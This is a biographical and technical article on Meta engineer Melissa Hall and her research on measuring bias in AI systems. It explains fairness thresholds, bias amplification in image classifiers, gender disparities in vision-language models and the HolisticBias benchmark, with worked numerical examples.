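# Melissa Hall: career and research on measuring bias in AI models at Meta

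## Education, career at Meta and collaborators

Melissa Hall is a software engineer at Meta, called Facebook until 2021, and works on measuring bias in AI systems. Since 2021 she has co-written about thirty papers on models that label photographs, write text or generate images. She was at FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research group, according to the latest of these papers to give her affiliation, in a version dated March 2, 2026.

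"Bias" has a fairly narrow meaning in this work. Researchers compare how well a model does on examples from two groups of people, or from two regions, and call the difference a disparity. Suppose an image classifier, a model that assigns labels to photographs, is tested on 800 photographs of men and 200 of women. It gets 760 of the photographs of men right (95 percent) and 140 of the photographs of women (70 percent). Its overall score is 90 percent, which does not show the disparity of 25 percentage points. To repeat the comparison across models, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with fixed scoring rules. They also need to know who belongs to which group. Photographs seldom come with that information, so annotators judge traits such as gender presentation or skin tone from the picture. These judgments are called perceived attributes, and they may differ from what the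 person would report.

Hall's first work at Facebook dealt with deciding what to count when measuring bias. This is harder than the arithmetic because a model can make more than one kind of error, and two groups may fare equally on one kind and very differently on another.

### Education and the Archer fellowship

According to her undated staff page at Meta, Hall holds two degrees from the University of Texas, a B.S. in electrical and computer engineering and a B.A. in Plan II, a liberal arts honors program at the Austin campus. A student biography from the Archer Center, which places University of Texas students in Washington internships, lists research with the US Army Research Laboratory and the university's Computational Media Lab, a fellowship at the Clements Center for National Security, and work as a teaching assistant for two civic engagement courses. She also spent several summers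 at Facebook as an intern in data science and engineering, and had a software engineering job lined up there for after graduation.

In the spring of 2019, Hall was an Archer fellow at the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a unit of the Atlantic Council think tank that investigates disinformation. On January 31, 2019, DFRLab published an article by Kanishk Karan, Donara Barojan, Hall and Graham Brookie about a network of Facebook pages that originated in Iran and targeted more than a dozen countries in eight languages. DFRLab's *Iranian Propaganda Network Goes Down* (2019) reports that Facebook took down 783 accounts and pages that month. Many had been active for more than five years, according to the Atlantic Council's *The information space around Iran*.

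### Fairness work at Facebook

Facebook already had a group working on fairness when Hall arrived. Isabel Kloumann, later one of her co-authors, founded the Responsible AI Fairness team in 2018, according to a speaker biography at PowerToFly, a recruitment company. The team's best-known product was Fairness Flow, which Kloumann and Tannen (2021) presented to the public in *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone*. Engineers use it to check whether a model, or the human-labeled data behind it, does worse for some groups than for others. The tool doesn't work with every type of model, and it can only identify gaps. Ethicists and product teams still have to decide what to do about them.

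Hall was scheduled to speak on the subject at the American Physical Society's March Meeting in Denver, in a session starting at 8:00 a.m. on March 2, 2020. In her abstract, *The role of tech companies in governing and designing ethical systems* (Hall, 2020), she said she would discuss how large systems become vulnerable to bias and "multiple, incompatible approaches of measuring fairness". The society canceled the meeting because of COVID-19 on the evening of February 29, 36 hours before the first sessions, according to Physics Today's *APS cancels March Meeting due to coronavirus concerns* (2020). It is unclear whether she gave the talk some other way.

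Hall returned to the society's program in 2021, in a listing marked "Invited". Her new abstract, *The Role of Tech Companies in Overseeing and Designing Ethical Systems*, gave more space to how Facebook spreads its measuring tools across products. She dropped the word "incompatible" and wrote instead of multiple ways of measuring fairness. Miranda Bogen and Sam Corbett-Davies still used the word that March on Facebook's blog (2021), where they wrote that experts had identified dozens of definitions of fairness, many of them mathematically incompatible.

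### "Fairness On The Ground"

Their post introduced *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by sixteen authors, including Hall, and the fullest statement of the approach she worked within. The author list is alphabetical, so her seventh place doesn't indicate how much she contributed. The paper first sorts questions of fairness into three levels. At the product level a company asks whether its goals treat people fairly. At the policy level it asks whether its rules, such as a ban on bullying, suit the experience of different groups. At the implementation level it asks whether models and human labelers apply those rules evenly. The levels are separated partly by who has to act. Engineers can repair a poor model, but policy staff have to fix a badly drawn rule, which can't be detected by measuring the model.

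Most of the paper concerns implementation, and it starts from a made-up case in which a doctor must decide whom to treat with chemotherapy. The doctor knows each patient's risk band but not which patients within a band have cancer.

| Chance of cancer | Women: patients (with cancer) | Men: patients (with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 (1) | 10 (1) |
| 1 in 6 | 6 (1) | 12 (2) |
| 1 in 4 | 8 (2) | 4 (1) |
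| 1 in 2 | 10 (5) | 6 (3) |

After taking advice, the doctor decides that a missed cancer is four times as bad as needless chemotherapy. Treating the women in the 1-in-4 band then does 6 units of harm (six needless treatments), and leaving them untreated does 8 (two missed cancers at 4 each), so the doctor treats them. In the 1-in-6 band, treating the women does 5 units of harm and leaving them untreated does 4, so the doctor holds off.

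In general, if a missed case is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm, then for a patient with probability $p$ of having cancer, treatment has an expected harm of $1-p$ and withholding it has an expected harm of $cp$. The two are equal at $p = 1/(1+c)$, which is 20 percent when $c = 4$. Bakalar and colleagues call the probability at which a system actually switches from one decision to the other its implied threshold. The formula doesn't depend on how risk is spread within a group or on the group's overall cancer rate, so the same 20 percent threshold is best for women, 26 percent of whom have cancer, and for men, 22 percent of whom do.

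Equal thresholds and equal miss rates cannot both hold in this population, which illustrates the incompatibility in Hall's first abstract. With one threshold for everybody, the doctor misses 3 of the men's 7 cancers (43 percent) and 2 of the women's 9 (22 percent). A widely used definition of fairness requires those rates to be equal. To lower the men's rate, the doctor would have to start treating men in the 1-in-6 band. Treating all of them would catch two more cancers, worth 8 units, but would also mean ten needless courses of chemotherapy. By the doctor's own scale, the men would be worse off. Bakalar and colleagues take equal thresholds as their baseline.

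That choice depends on each error being equally harmful to both groups. If the cancer were more aggressive in women, a missed case would harm them more, so their threshold should fall, and the gap in miss rates would widen further. The argument is also most persuasive when the same patient bears both kinds of error. In spam filtering, the publisher suffers when the filter removes a legitimate post and the reader suffers when spam gets through, so weighing the two errors means choosing between people. If a platform considers a wrongful removal ten times as bad as a missed piece of spam, it should remove only posts with at least a 91 percent chance of being spam. The formula turns that judgment into a threshold but does not justify it, and Bakalar and colleagues assign the judgment to the product and policy levels.

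Many running systems never had an explicit cost ratio. For these, the paper works backwards from the implied threshold $p$ to the ratio $c = (1-p)/p$. A doctor who treats women down to the 1-in-4 band and men down to the 1-in-6 band is acting as though a missed cancer were 3 times as bad as a false alarm for women and 5 times as bad for men. The difference may be intended, or it may be a mistake, such as a habit of overestimating men's risk.

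To apply this to a model that removes bullying posts, an analyst needs to know what share of the posts scored right at the cutoff really are bullying. Almost no post scores exactly at the cutoff, and averaging over a window around it gives too low a figure because the window contains more posts from the lower end. Bakalar and colleagues instead fit a straight line through the posts near the cutoff, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and take the line's value at the cutoff. They call this the prevalence at the threshold. A statistically significant difference between two groups of users means that the system gives more weight to errors that affect one of them.

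They give practical reasons for not comparing error rates directly. A false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the system removes, so a group that posts many birthday greetings will have a low rate no matter how the system treats its borderline posts. Bad actors can also manipulate error rates. If a platform promised equal rates of missed harassment across groups, they could flood it with crude abuse that the model catches easily. Their group's miss rate would drop, and the platform would have to relax its threshold for the rest of their posts.

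All of this presumes correct labels, and people supply the labels. For the labelers the paper borrows signal detection theory, a model of human decisions that psychologists have used since the 1940s and 1950s. It assumes that a labeler gathers evidence about a post and flags it once the evidence passes some internal threshold $t$. Evidence for harmless posts follows one bell curve, evidence for violating posts follows another, and the distance between their centers, $d'$, measures how easily the labeler can tell them apart. Given an expert's verdicts as the truth, an analyst can work out both quantities from the labeler's error rates:

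$$t = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{FPR}), \qquad d' = t - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR})$$

FPR is the share of harmless posts the labeler flags, FNR the share of violating posts the labeler misses, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With $\phi$ as the share of posts that violate the rule, the cost ratio that would explain the labeler's behavior is

$$c = \frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\exp\left(-td' + \frac{d'^2}{2}\right)$$

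Suppose labelers flag 2.3 percent of harmless posts and miss 16 percent of violating ones in both group A and group B. Then $t$ is about 2 and $d'$ is about 3. If 20 percent of group A's posts and 10 percent of group B's break the rule, the implied threshold is about 53 percent for group A and 33 percent for group B. The labelers therefore require much more certainty before they flag a post from group A, even though their error rates are the same for both groups.

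Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that two bell curves cannot describe a stream of posts in which some are plainly fine, some plainly abusive and the rest ambiguous. They also note that a small $d'$ may mean that the posts are hard to judge or that labelers are rushing through posts they do not care about, and the method cannot yet distinguish between the two. Facebook could ask users for their age and gender but rarely collected or inferred race, religion or sexual orientation, so the team lacked the data to measure fairness for some groups. Bakalar and colleagues are also skeptical of algorithms that enforce a fairness measure during training. They think a measured gap is usually a symptom of another problem, such as missing data or a badly chosen target, and that engineers should look for that problem.

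A further weakness, which matters more to an outside reader, is that the paper contains no measurements from a Facebook product. The patients and groups A and B are hypothetical, so readers can't tell how large the disparities were or whether the method reduced them. Hall's later papers are easier to check because they test models and datasets and report the numbers.

### Her post and its setting

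Meta's staff page describes Hall as "a software engineer working on fairness and responsible AI". The page is undated, but it lists a paper from August 31, 2023, so it was updated on or after that date.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2026), a benchmark for models that judge the output of other models, lists Hall as third author, at FAIR within Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang et al., 2026) lists her as fifth author, with FAIR as her only affiliation. Its "Work done at Meta" note applies to Jianhao Yuan and Nicolas Beltran-Velez, who also have university affiliations, and not to Hall. The March 2, 2026 version of that paper appears to be the latest public record of her position.

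Meta has repeatedly reorganized the teams around her. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team, sending most members to generative AI and others to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). By 2022 Meta had folded FAIR into Reality Labs, its virtual reality division. FAIR had around 1,000 employees in the spring of 2025, according to a Financial Times figure repeated by Fortune (2025). Later in 2025 Meta divided its AI organization into four teams, including FAIR, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*. That October the company cut roughly 600 of several thousand jobs in its superintelligence lab, including jobs at FAIR, according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025).

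In September 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reported that Meta was asking some engineers in a key AI division whether they would like to manage teams again. The division was Applied AI, not FAIR, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026). How any of these moves affected Hall's job is not public.

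Hall has no known public statements on AI safety or on how governments should regulate AI. The titles of her two physics talks mention governing and overseeing, but the abstracts are about Facebook's internal processes.

### Collaborators

Six people have repeatedly co-written papers with Hall. Laura Gustafson and Aaron Adcock worked with her on *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), about classifiers that exaggerate patterns in their training data. Adina Williams worked with her on HolisticBias, a test set for language models. Candace Ross joined her on several projects, including FACET, a benchmark of photographs of people. Hall wrote DIG In, which measures geographic disparities in generated images, with Michal Drozdzal and Adriana Romero-Soriano. The table lists her papers up to June 2024 from the computer science bibliography dblp, plus the video paper by Yuan and colleagues.

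| Work | Hall's place among the authors | Shared with |
|---|---|---|
| *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) | First | Gustafson, Adcock |
| HolisticBias (2022) | Second | Williams |
| Gender disparities in vision-language models, which match images with text (2023) | First | Ross, Gustafson, Adcock |
| Reliable assessment of disparities in image classifiers (2023) | First | Ross, Gustafson |
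| Object recognition across incomes and regions (2023) | Third | Gustafson |
| FACET (2023) | Seventh | Ross, Gustafson, Adcock |
| DIG In (2023) | First | Ross, Williams, Drozdzal, Romero-Soriano |
| Geographic inclusion in judging image generators (2024) | First | Ross, Williams, Drozdzal, Romero-Soriano |
| Prompt optimization for image generators (2024) | Third | Ross, Williams, Drozdzal, Romero-Soriano |
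| Introduction to vision-language modeling (2024) | Twelfth | Ross |
| Yuan and colleagues (2026) | Fifth | Drozdzal, Romero-Soriano |

Hall worked with Gustafson and Adcock only on papers about models that recognize what is in a photograph. Her papers with Drozdzal and Romero-Soriano are all about models that generate images or video, and the first of these dates from August 2023. Ross worked with her on both kinds of paper.

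## How image models amplify bias and fail some groups more often

Suppose a set of photographs shows 100 women, 60 of whom are cooking, and 100 men, 40 of whom are cooking. This difference is bias in the data. A classifier amplifies the bias if it labels, say, 70 of the women and 36 of the men as cooking. If it labels 60 women and 40 men as cooking, it reproduces the bias without amplifying it.

Hall and four co-authors studied when amplification happens in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They took their formula from Wang and Russakovsky's *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021):

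$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A\to T} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{a,\,t}\left[y_{at}\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\Delta_{at}\right]$$

$$\Delta_{at} = P(\hat{T}_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1) - P(T_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of groups and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of labels. $\Delta_{at}$ is the rate at which the model gives label $t$ to group $a$, minus the true rate. $y_{at}$ is 1 if the group and the label occur together more often than chance and 0 otherwise, so it counts as positive when the model exaggerates a skew in either direction. The arrow means the formula covers only the effect of a person's group on the predicted label, not guesses about gender based on the activity.

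The table applies the formula to three invented models.

| | Women labeled "cooking" | Men labeled "cooking" | Accuracy on women | Accuracy on men | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 60 | 40 | | | |
| Model 1 | 70 | 36 | 90% | 96% | +0.07 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 44 | 90% | 96% | −0.07 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 40 | 90% | 96% | 0 |

Model 1 wrongly labels ten women as cooking and fails to label four men who are cooking. Its "cooking" rate for women is therefore 0.10 too high and its "not cooking" rate 0.10 too low. Both errors exaggerate the skew, so each adds 0.10. The two corresponding errors for men add 0.04 each, and the four terms average 0.07. Model 2 makes the same number of mistakes in the opposite direction, and in model 3 the mistakes within each group cancel out. All three models are six points less accurate on women, so the accuracy gap can't distinguish between them.

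Like *A Systematic Study*, *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) builds on this formula. It adapts the formula to the automated scoring of English language learners and traces amplification to the same two errors as in model 1: giving undeserved high scores to one group and failing to give deserved ones to the other.

### Experiments with inverted images

In photographs of people, gender is correlated with clothing, setting and pose, so a researcher can't easily vary one while holding the rest fixed. Hall and her co-authors therefore created two groups by inverting some images and not others. Inversion is easy to spot and has no causal link to what a picture shows. A test network recognized it in every image from Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and in 96 percent of those from CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 categories. The researchers then labeled a random half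 of the categories positive and the rest negative, and averaged most results over 20 runs.

The researchers controlled the bias with a single number, $\epsilon$, inverting positive images at a rate of $1/2-\epsilon$ and negative images at a rate of $1/2+\epsilon$. Inversion is unrelated to class at $\epsilon = 0$ and fully determined by it at $\epsilon = 1/2$. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, they inverted 20 percent of the positive images and 80 percent of the negative ones, so 80 percent of the images left uninverted were positive.

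Amplification rises when a model relies on the group and falls when it makes mistakes unrelated to the group. A model that classified images only by inversion would label 100 percent of the ordinary images positive instead of 80 percent, for an amplification of +0.20. A model that couldn't detect inversion and got a tenth of each class wrong would label 74 percent of them positive ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$), for an amplification of −0.06.

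On Fashion MNIST, amplification generally grew with the bias in the data until that bias was close to its maximum. Amplification then fell back to zero, since a model can't exaggerate a perfect correlation. On CIFAR-100 it ended below zero, probably because the networks misjudged whether some images were inverted.

Amplification was lowest in models of intermediate size and rose as they got smaller or larger. The researchers varied the number of layers from 8 to 110, the width of the layers, and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small during training. They suspect that a small network relies on inversion because it is the easiest cue, while a very large one can learn both cues and uses inversion to make its predictions more confident.

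Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, so the most accurate network was not the one that amplified bias least. Accuracy was highest at a weight decay of $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$, and amplification was lowest at $5.2 \times 10^{-4}$. A developer may have to give up some accuracy to reduce amplification.

More training data always improved accuracy. Bias amplification was low with very little data, rose as the training set grew, and then fell again. With few images, the networks probably learned chance patterns in the sample and didn't pick up the bias.

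Bias amplification was weakly linked to overconfidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. The researchers measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. As this error rose, amplification fell among small networks but rose among large ones.

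At $\epsilon = 0.3$, amplification was strongest early in training, declined as accuracy improved, and rose slightly again near the end. The networks quickly became accurate on images whose inversion matched the majority for their class, but were slow to learn the exceptions. This suggested that they learned the easier signal first, and that amplification arises mainly when the group is easier to recognize than the class.

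Hall and her co-authors tested this in two ways. First they swapped the roles, so that inversion became the class and the object in the picture became the group. Early in training, the networks now dampened the bias. Then they dropped inversion and blended two photographs from CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten categories. One photograph showed the class and the other showed the group:

$$I = \eta\, I_{\text{group}} + (1-\eta)\, I_{\text{class}}$$

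When the group photograph was faint (low $\eta$), the networks reduced the bias. When it was the more visible of the two ($\eta$ above 0.5), amplification rose and eventually became positive. This is the best evidence in the study because the researchers could change how visible the group was without changing its correlation with the class.

They advise developers to consider amplification when choosing model size, weight decay and training time, just as they already consider accuracy. This requires knowing who belongs to which group, and Facebook often didn't know this. They also warn that a model with zero amplification can still be unfair, because if one group already gets the better outcome more often, the model keeps it that way.

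### From inverted images to people

Wang and Russakovsky had already tried the formula on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with 66 objects as labels and gender as the group. Amplification was 0.0009 ± 0.0017, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they masked the people completely, it fell to −0.0051. That fits the explanation from the inverted images, since a model can't rely on gender when the people are hidden, but there was no measurable amplification to explain in the unmasked photographs.

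For *DPA* (2024), Tokas, Nair and Kerner trained nine classifiers on 24,301 imSitu photographs of men and women in 205 activities. The same formula gives negative values for all nine, between −0.0005 and −0.0017. These amounts are less trivial than they look, because the average activity accounts for only about 0.005 of the photographs. Ordinary mistakes may explain them, as with the model that can't detect inversion.

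Tokas and colleagues argue that the formula misses some amplification. In their measure, a small model uses the person's gender to predict first the true activity labels and then the classifier's predictions. If gender predicts the classifier's predictions better than the true labels, the classifier has amplified the bias. Four of the nine classifiers had positive scores on this measure, so even the sign of their scores depends on the choice of measure.

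They also balanced the photographs so that each activity had as many men as women. The older formula then gave zero for every classifier, because the differences cancel when the labels have no skew. This is part of the reason the 2022 study found no amplification at $\epsilon = 0$. It matters because photographs of people contain unlabeled cues. If the women in cooking photographs usually wear hairnets and the men don't, a model can connect women with cooking even when the counts are equal.

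Averages can also hide amplification. In *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022), Zhao, Andrews and Xiang describe a test on handwritten digits where scores of +0.61 on one attribute and −0.60 on another almost canceled out. They average absolute values instead, and look at combinations of attributes. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" each skew male, but together they skew female, because the women are unloading laundry or dishes. On three datasets, combinations showed more amplification than single attributes. However, their measure counts dampening as amplification, and noise in the rates for rare combinations raises the average of absolute values.

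The finding about model size has the least support on photographs of people. Wang and Russakovsky compared three network designs on celebrity faces, but over five runs the margins of error overlapped too much to rank them. Changing the ratio of majority to minority examples made a clear difference. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), Subramonian, Bell and colleagues derived mathematically that there may be a best weight penalty or training time for avoiding amplification, much as the 2022 experiments suggest. Their result doesn't confirm the V-shaped curve, because they studied simplified models and defined amplification differently, as the error gap of one model trained on both groups divided by the gap between two models trained separately.

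### Gender disparities in zero-shot models

The formula compares a model's predictions with the labels in its data. A zero-shot model has no labeled training set for its task, so there is no obvious baseline. CLIP, a zero-shot model OpenAI released in 2021, turns an image and a phrase such as "a photo of a necktie" into two lists of numbers and scores how similar they are. Users can use it to look for nearly anything they can name. For models like this, Hall measured differences in performance between groups instead.

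In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023), Hall, Gustafson and colleagues tested CLIP and two models that build on it: Detic, which draws boxes around objects, and LSeg, which labels every pixel. Most of the test images came from Visual Genome, a set of 108,000 photographs in which annotators had named the objects and people. They sorted the photographs by perceived gender, using labels such as "bride" and "son", and dropped any with labels for both men and women. This left 25,215 photographs and 408 concepts, with about twice as many photographs of men as of women.

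For each concept, they computed average precision separately for men and women. This score is higher when a model is more confident about photographs that contain the concept than about those that don't. All three models had large gaps between men and women on many concepts, often in the same direction. For instance, the models recognized neckties better in photographs of men. Many of these gaps appeared in more than one dataset. On COCO, CLIP had a gap of more than 5 points in the same direction as on Visual Genome for 20 objects, and Detic did for 15.

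The gap between men and women was small when averaged over all concepts, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. If a model does 20 points better on neckties with men and 20 points better on another object with women, the average gap is zero. Hall and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each concept separately.

Detic and LSeg also had different calibration errors for men and women on many concepts. CLIP was not part of this test because its scores aren't probabilities when several objects can appear in one picture. A positive difference (men minus women) means worse calibration on photographs of men, although the paper's text reverses this. The measure doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough about a group.

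The researchers also compared the gaps with word2vec, an older language model that represents words as lists of numbers based on their use in news articles. Concepts closer to words for men often had gaps that favored men, and likewise for women. The researchers take this as a sign that bias in language can carry over into vision, but the correlation doesn't show that the text side of CLIP caused the gaps.

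These results describe models from 2021 and 2022. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, published in July 2026, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos tested 194 zero-shot models, including the newer SigLIP 2. One task was to tell blond from non-blond hair in celebrity photographs, where few of the blond people are men. They scored each model on the combination of hair color and gender it handled worst. Larger models tended to do better, but in 16 of the 26 comparisons where only size differed, the larger model did worse. The amount and quality of training data mattered more. Models trained on DFN-5B, a carefully filtered dataset, averaged 86.2 percent on their worst group, the best result for any dataset. The problem persists, though a test of hair color can't show whether the necktie gap has closed.

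More data may also make some biases worse. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a 2024 study of 43 CLIP models, which concluded that models trained on more data more closely reproduce human biases, such as those about who looks trustworthy.

### Distorted measurements

Some of the gaps reported in the zero-shot paper came from the annotations. In Visual Genome, annotators had labeled halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck, as neckties. A model that detects only ordinary neckties will score worse on women without having made a real mistake.

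A month later, Hall took up such problems in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (Hall, Chern and colleagues, 2023). The most important distortion comes from how common an object is in each group. Precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, depends on this directly:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\alpha\,\text{TPR}}{\alpha\,\text{TPR} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{FPR}}$$

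TPR is the share of photographs with the object that the model correctly flags, FPR is the share of photographs without it that the model wrongly flags, and $\alpha$ is the share of all photographs that contain it. Suppose a model correctly flags 80 percent of photographs with neckties and wrongly flags 10 percent of those without, for men and women alike. If neckties appear in 20 percent of the photographs of men and 5 percent of those of women, precision is 67 percent for men and 30 percent for women. This gap comes entirely from how often neckties appear in the dataset's photographs of each group. Average precision has the same flaw.

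The remedy is to sample one photograph with the object for every five without it, in both groups. When Hall and colleagues did this for CLIP on Visual Genome, several gaps that had favored women, such as those for umbrellas and dresses, shrank or disappeared, and the gaps for earrings and helmets reversed. The average over all concepts went from no significant gap to a significant one in favor of men. So the average in the earlier paper was reassuring partly because opposite gaps canceled out and partly because unequal proportions concealed an overall gap.

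How researchers assign people to groups can also distort the figures. Annotators often called pairs of animals "mother" and "child", and the gap for bears shrank once the researchers removed those words. Other labels mean different things in different photographs, such as "base", which more often meant a baseball base in photographs of men and the foundation of an object in photographs of women. Hall and colleagues recommend inspecting labels by hand and defining them more clearly. A second case study, on regional gaps in object recognition, also found that fixed sampling changed the results.

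Fixed sampling doesn't correct for objects that occur together. For example, ties may appear with suits more often in photographs of men. Hall and colleagues say such measurements can guide a closer look at a model's errors but can't certify that the model is fair.

### Wrong labels

Fixed sampling also depends on correct labels. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023), Adebayo, Hall and colleagues cite an analysis that found errors in up to 37 percent of COCO's annotations. To see how much such errors matter, they flipped labels at random, mostly in tables of census and credit data and in a set of online comments.

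They first flipped up to 30 percent of the test labels without changing the model. On an income prediction task, flipping 10 percent changed the measured calibration error by at least 20 percent. On every dataset, the measured error changed more for the smallest group than for the largest. They then flipped training labels instead, and flipping just 5 percent could significantly change the results for small groups. In a test that reused the inverted images from 2022, training methods designed to cope with wrong labels protected the larger group better than the smaller one.

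Their remedy is to find the training labels that do the most damage. Retraining a model once for every label would take too long, so they estimate the effect of changing a label:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_j, S) \approx -\nabla_\theta\, GD(S)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_y \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z_j)$$

The last term measures how changing the label of training example $z_j$ alters that example's pull on the model's parameters $\theta$. The matrix $H$, which describes the curvature of the training loss, converts this into a shift in the parameters. The first term measures how that shift affects $GD(S)$, the chosen error measure for a group of test examples $S$.

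This method was 10 to 40 percent better than the alternatives at finding flipped labels among the 50 highest-ranked training examples. In another test, with 20 percent of the training labels wrong, the researchers reversed the labels of the top-ranked fifth and briefly trained the model again. Calibration improved for every group, with the largest gain for the smallest group.

Randomly flipped labels are an easier test than many real mistakes. Annotators who label a halter swimsuit as a necktie make that error repeatedly, and mainly for one group. The ranking also depends on the test labels. If they contain the same error, the method may keep the bad training labels and flag the good ones, so somebody still has to check the test set by hand.

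## The HolisticBias and FACET test sets

Researchers testing a language model can write a person's group into the test sentence, so nobody has to guess it. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) used this in *I'm sorry to hear that* to build HolisticBias, a benchmark of nearly 460,000 sentences.

Photographs offer no such shortcut. For FACET, a benchmark of about 32,000 photographs that Hall also helped build, annotators judged people's appearance by eye.

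### How HolisticBias builds its sentences

Earlier tests for language models covered few demographic groups and often assumed what form the bias would take. To test for bias more broadly, Smith and colleagues collected 594 descriptors with help from experts and members of the groups described. They sorted the descriptors into 13 demographic axes, such as age, ability, religion, nationality and body type. One axis contains only made-up words, which carry no stereotypes and so serve as a baseline.

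Each sentence combines a descriptor, a noun and a template. For example, the descriptor "middle-aged", from the age axis, and the noun "dad" produce "What do you think of middle-aged dads?" in one template and "Hi! I'm a middle-aged dad." in another. If a researcher changes the descriptor to "deaf" and the model behaves differently, the difference comes from that one word. With 26 templates and about 30 nouns, each descriptor appears in roughly 774 sentences, and the full set has 459,758 sentences.

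Combining words automatically allows this control, but it also produces some sentences that few people would write, and a model may react to the odd phrasing instead of the group. The sentences also stand alone and name the group outright, so they may miss bias that is implicit or depends on context, according to the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025). For example, a model could answer "Hi! I'm a Muslim dad" politely and still rate a job application lower because of the applicant's name.

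### Likelihood bias

A language model can assign a probability to any sentence. Smith and colleagues compare these probabilities for descriptors on the same axis. They fix a template and a descriptor, which leaves about 30 sentences, one for each noun, and record how likely the model finds each of them. After doing the same for a second descriptor, they run a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether sentences in one set tend to be more likely than sentences in the other. Likelihood bias is the share of descriptor pairs for which the test finds a significant difference:

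$$\text{Likelihood bias} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\left[p_{ij} < \alpha\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of descriptors on the axis, $p_{ij}$ is the test's p-value for descriptors $i$ and $j$, and $\alpha$ is the significance threshold. The term in the sum is 1 when the difference is significant and 0 otherwise. For example, if an axis has four descriptors, and therefore six pairs, and three of the pairs differ significantly, the likelihood bias is 50 percent. Even an unbiased model would not score zero, because at a threshold of 5 percent about one pair in twenty differs significantly by chance.

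The tests revealed differences that earlier datasets could not have detected, in models including GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and BlenderBot 2.0, a Facebook chatbot. The researchers also gave the sentences to a classifier that flags offensive text and found that its scores depended on the descriptor. A platform that filters posts with such a classifier might remove a harmless sentence because it mentions a particular group.

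A difference in likelihood is harder to interpret. A model may assign a lower probability to "I'm a Zoroastrian dad" than to "I'm a Catholic dad" simply because there are far fewer Zoroastrians. The template matters too, since a low probability for "I love [group]" means something different from a low probability for "I hate [group]." The score only counts pairs, so it doesn't show how large the differences are or which group fares worse. It is more useful for finding pairs to examine more closely than for ranking models by how much harm they do.

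### "I'm sorry to hear that"

The paper's title is a reply that BlenderBot 2.0 gave much more often for some descriptors than for others, notably for some disabilities. When a man introduces himself as a deaf dad, a sympathetic reply implies that his deafness is a misfortune. The reply is polite, so a filter for offensive language would let it through. Researchers can see the problem only by comparing replies across many descriptors.

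To do this, Smith and colleagues had chatbots respond to the sentences and ran the responses through a classifier that recognizes more than 200 conversational styles, such as sympathetic or curious. For each response, the classifier gives a probability for every style. The researchers average these probabilities for each descriptor and measure how much the averages vary:

$$\text{Reply bias} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{s}\text{Var}_d\left(\bar{p}_{tds}\right)$$

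$\bar{p}_{tds}$ is the average probability of style $s$ in replies to template $t$ with descriptor $d$. The variance is taken across descriptors, then summed over styles and averaged over the set of templates $T$.

A simple example has one template, two descriptors and two styles, sympathetic and curious. If the average probability of sympathy is 0.6 for deaf people and 0.2 for tall people, the mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.04. If the probabilities of curiosity are 0.4 and 0.8, their variance is also 0.04, and the score is the total, 0.08. The score would be zero if both groups got the same mix of styles.

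DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, scored lower than BlenderBot 2.0, and the smaller version of BlenderBot 2.0 scored lower than the larger one. A low score is not always a good sign, because a chatbot that ignored what people told it and always asked about the weather would score zero.

Smith and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. They labeled a reply as biased if its style leaned far enough in the direction typical for its descriptor. They then trained the chatbots further on the labeled replies, so that the models learned to associate the label with the style. When using the chatbots, they added the label for unbiased replies to the conversation. This lowered the bias scores of both DialoGPT and the larger BlenderBot 2.0.

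The formula counts differences in the style of replies as bias, even when they are appropriate. A sympathetic reply is out of place for a deaf dad, but someone who has just lost a job may welcome one. A person still has to decide which differences to remove.

### Later versions and uses

Smith and colleagues invited others to add to the dataset, and it has since grown. According to *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments* (2025), version 1.0 has 620 descriptors, slightly more than the 594 in the original paper, and version 1.1 has 769. Experts marked 70 of the 769 as "dispreferred", meaning terms that are better avoided. The Swiss study uses these 70 as a word list to look for bias in the facts of court cases, without using templates.

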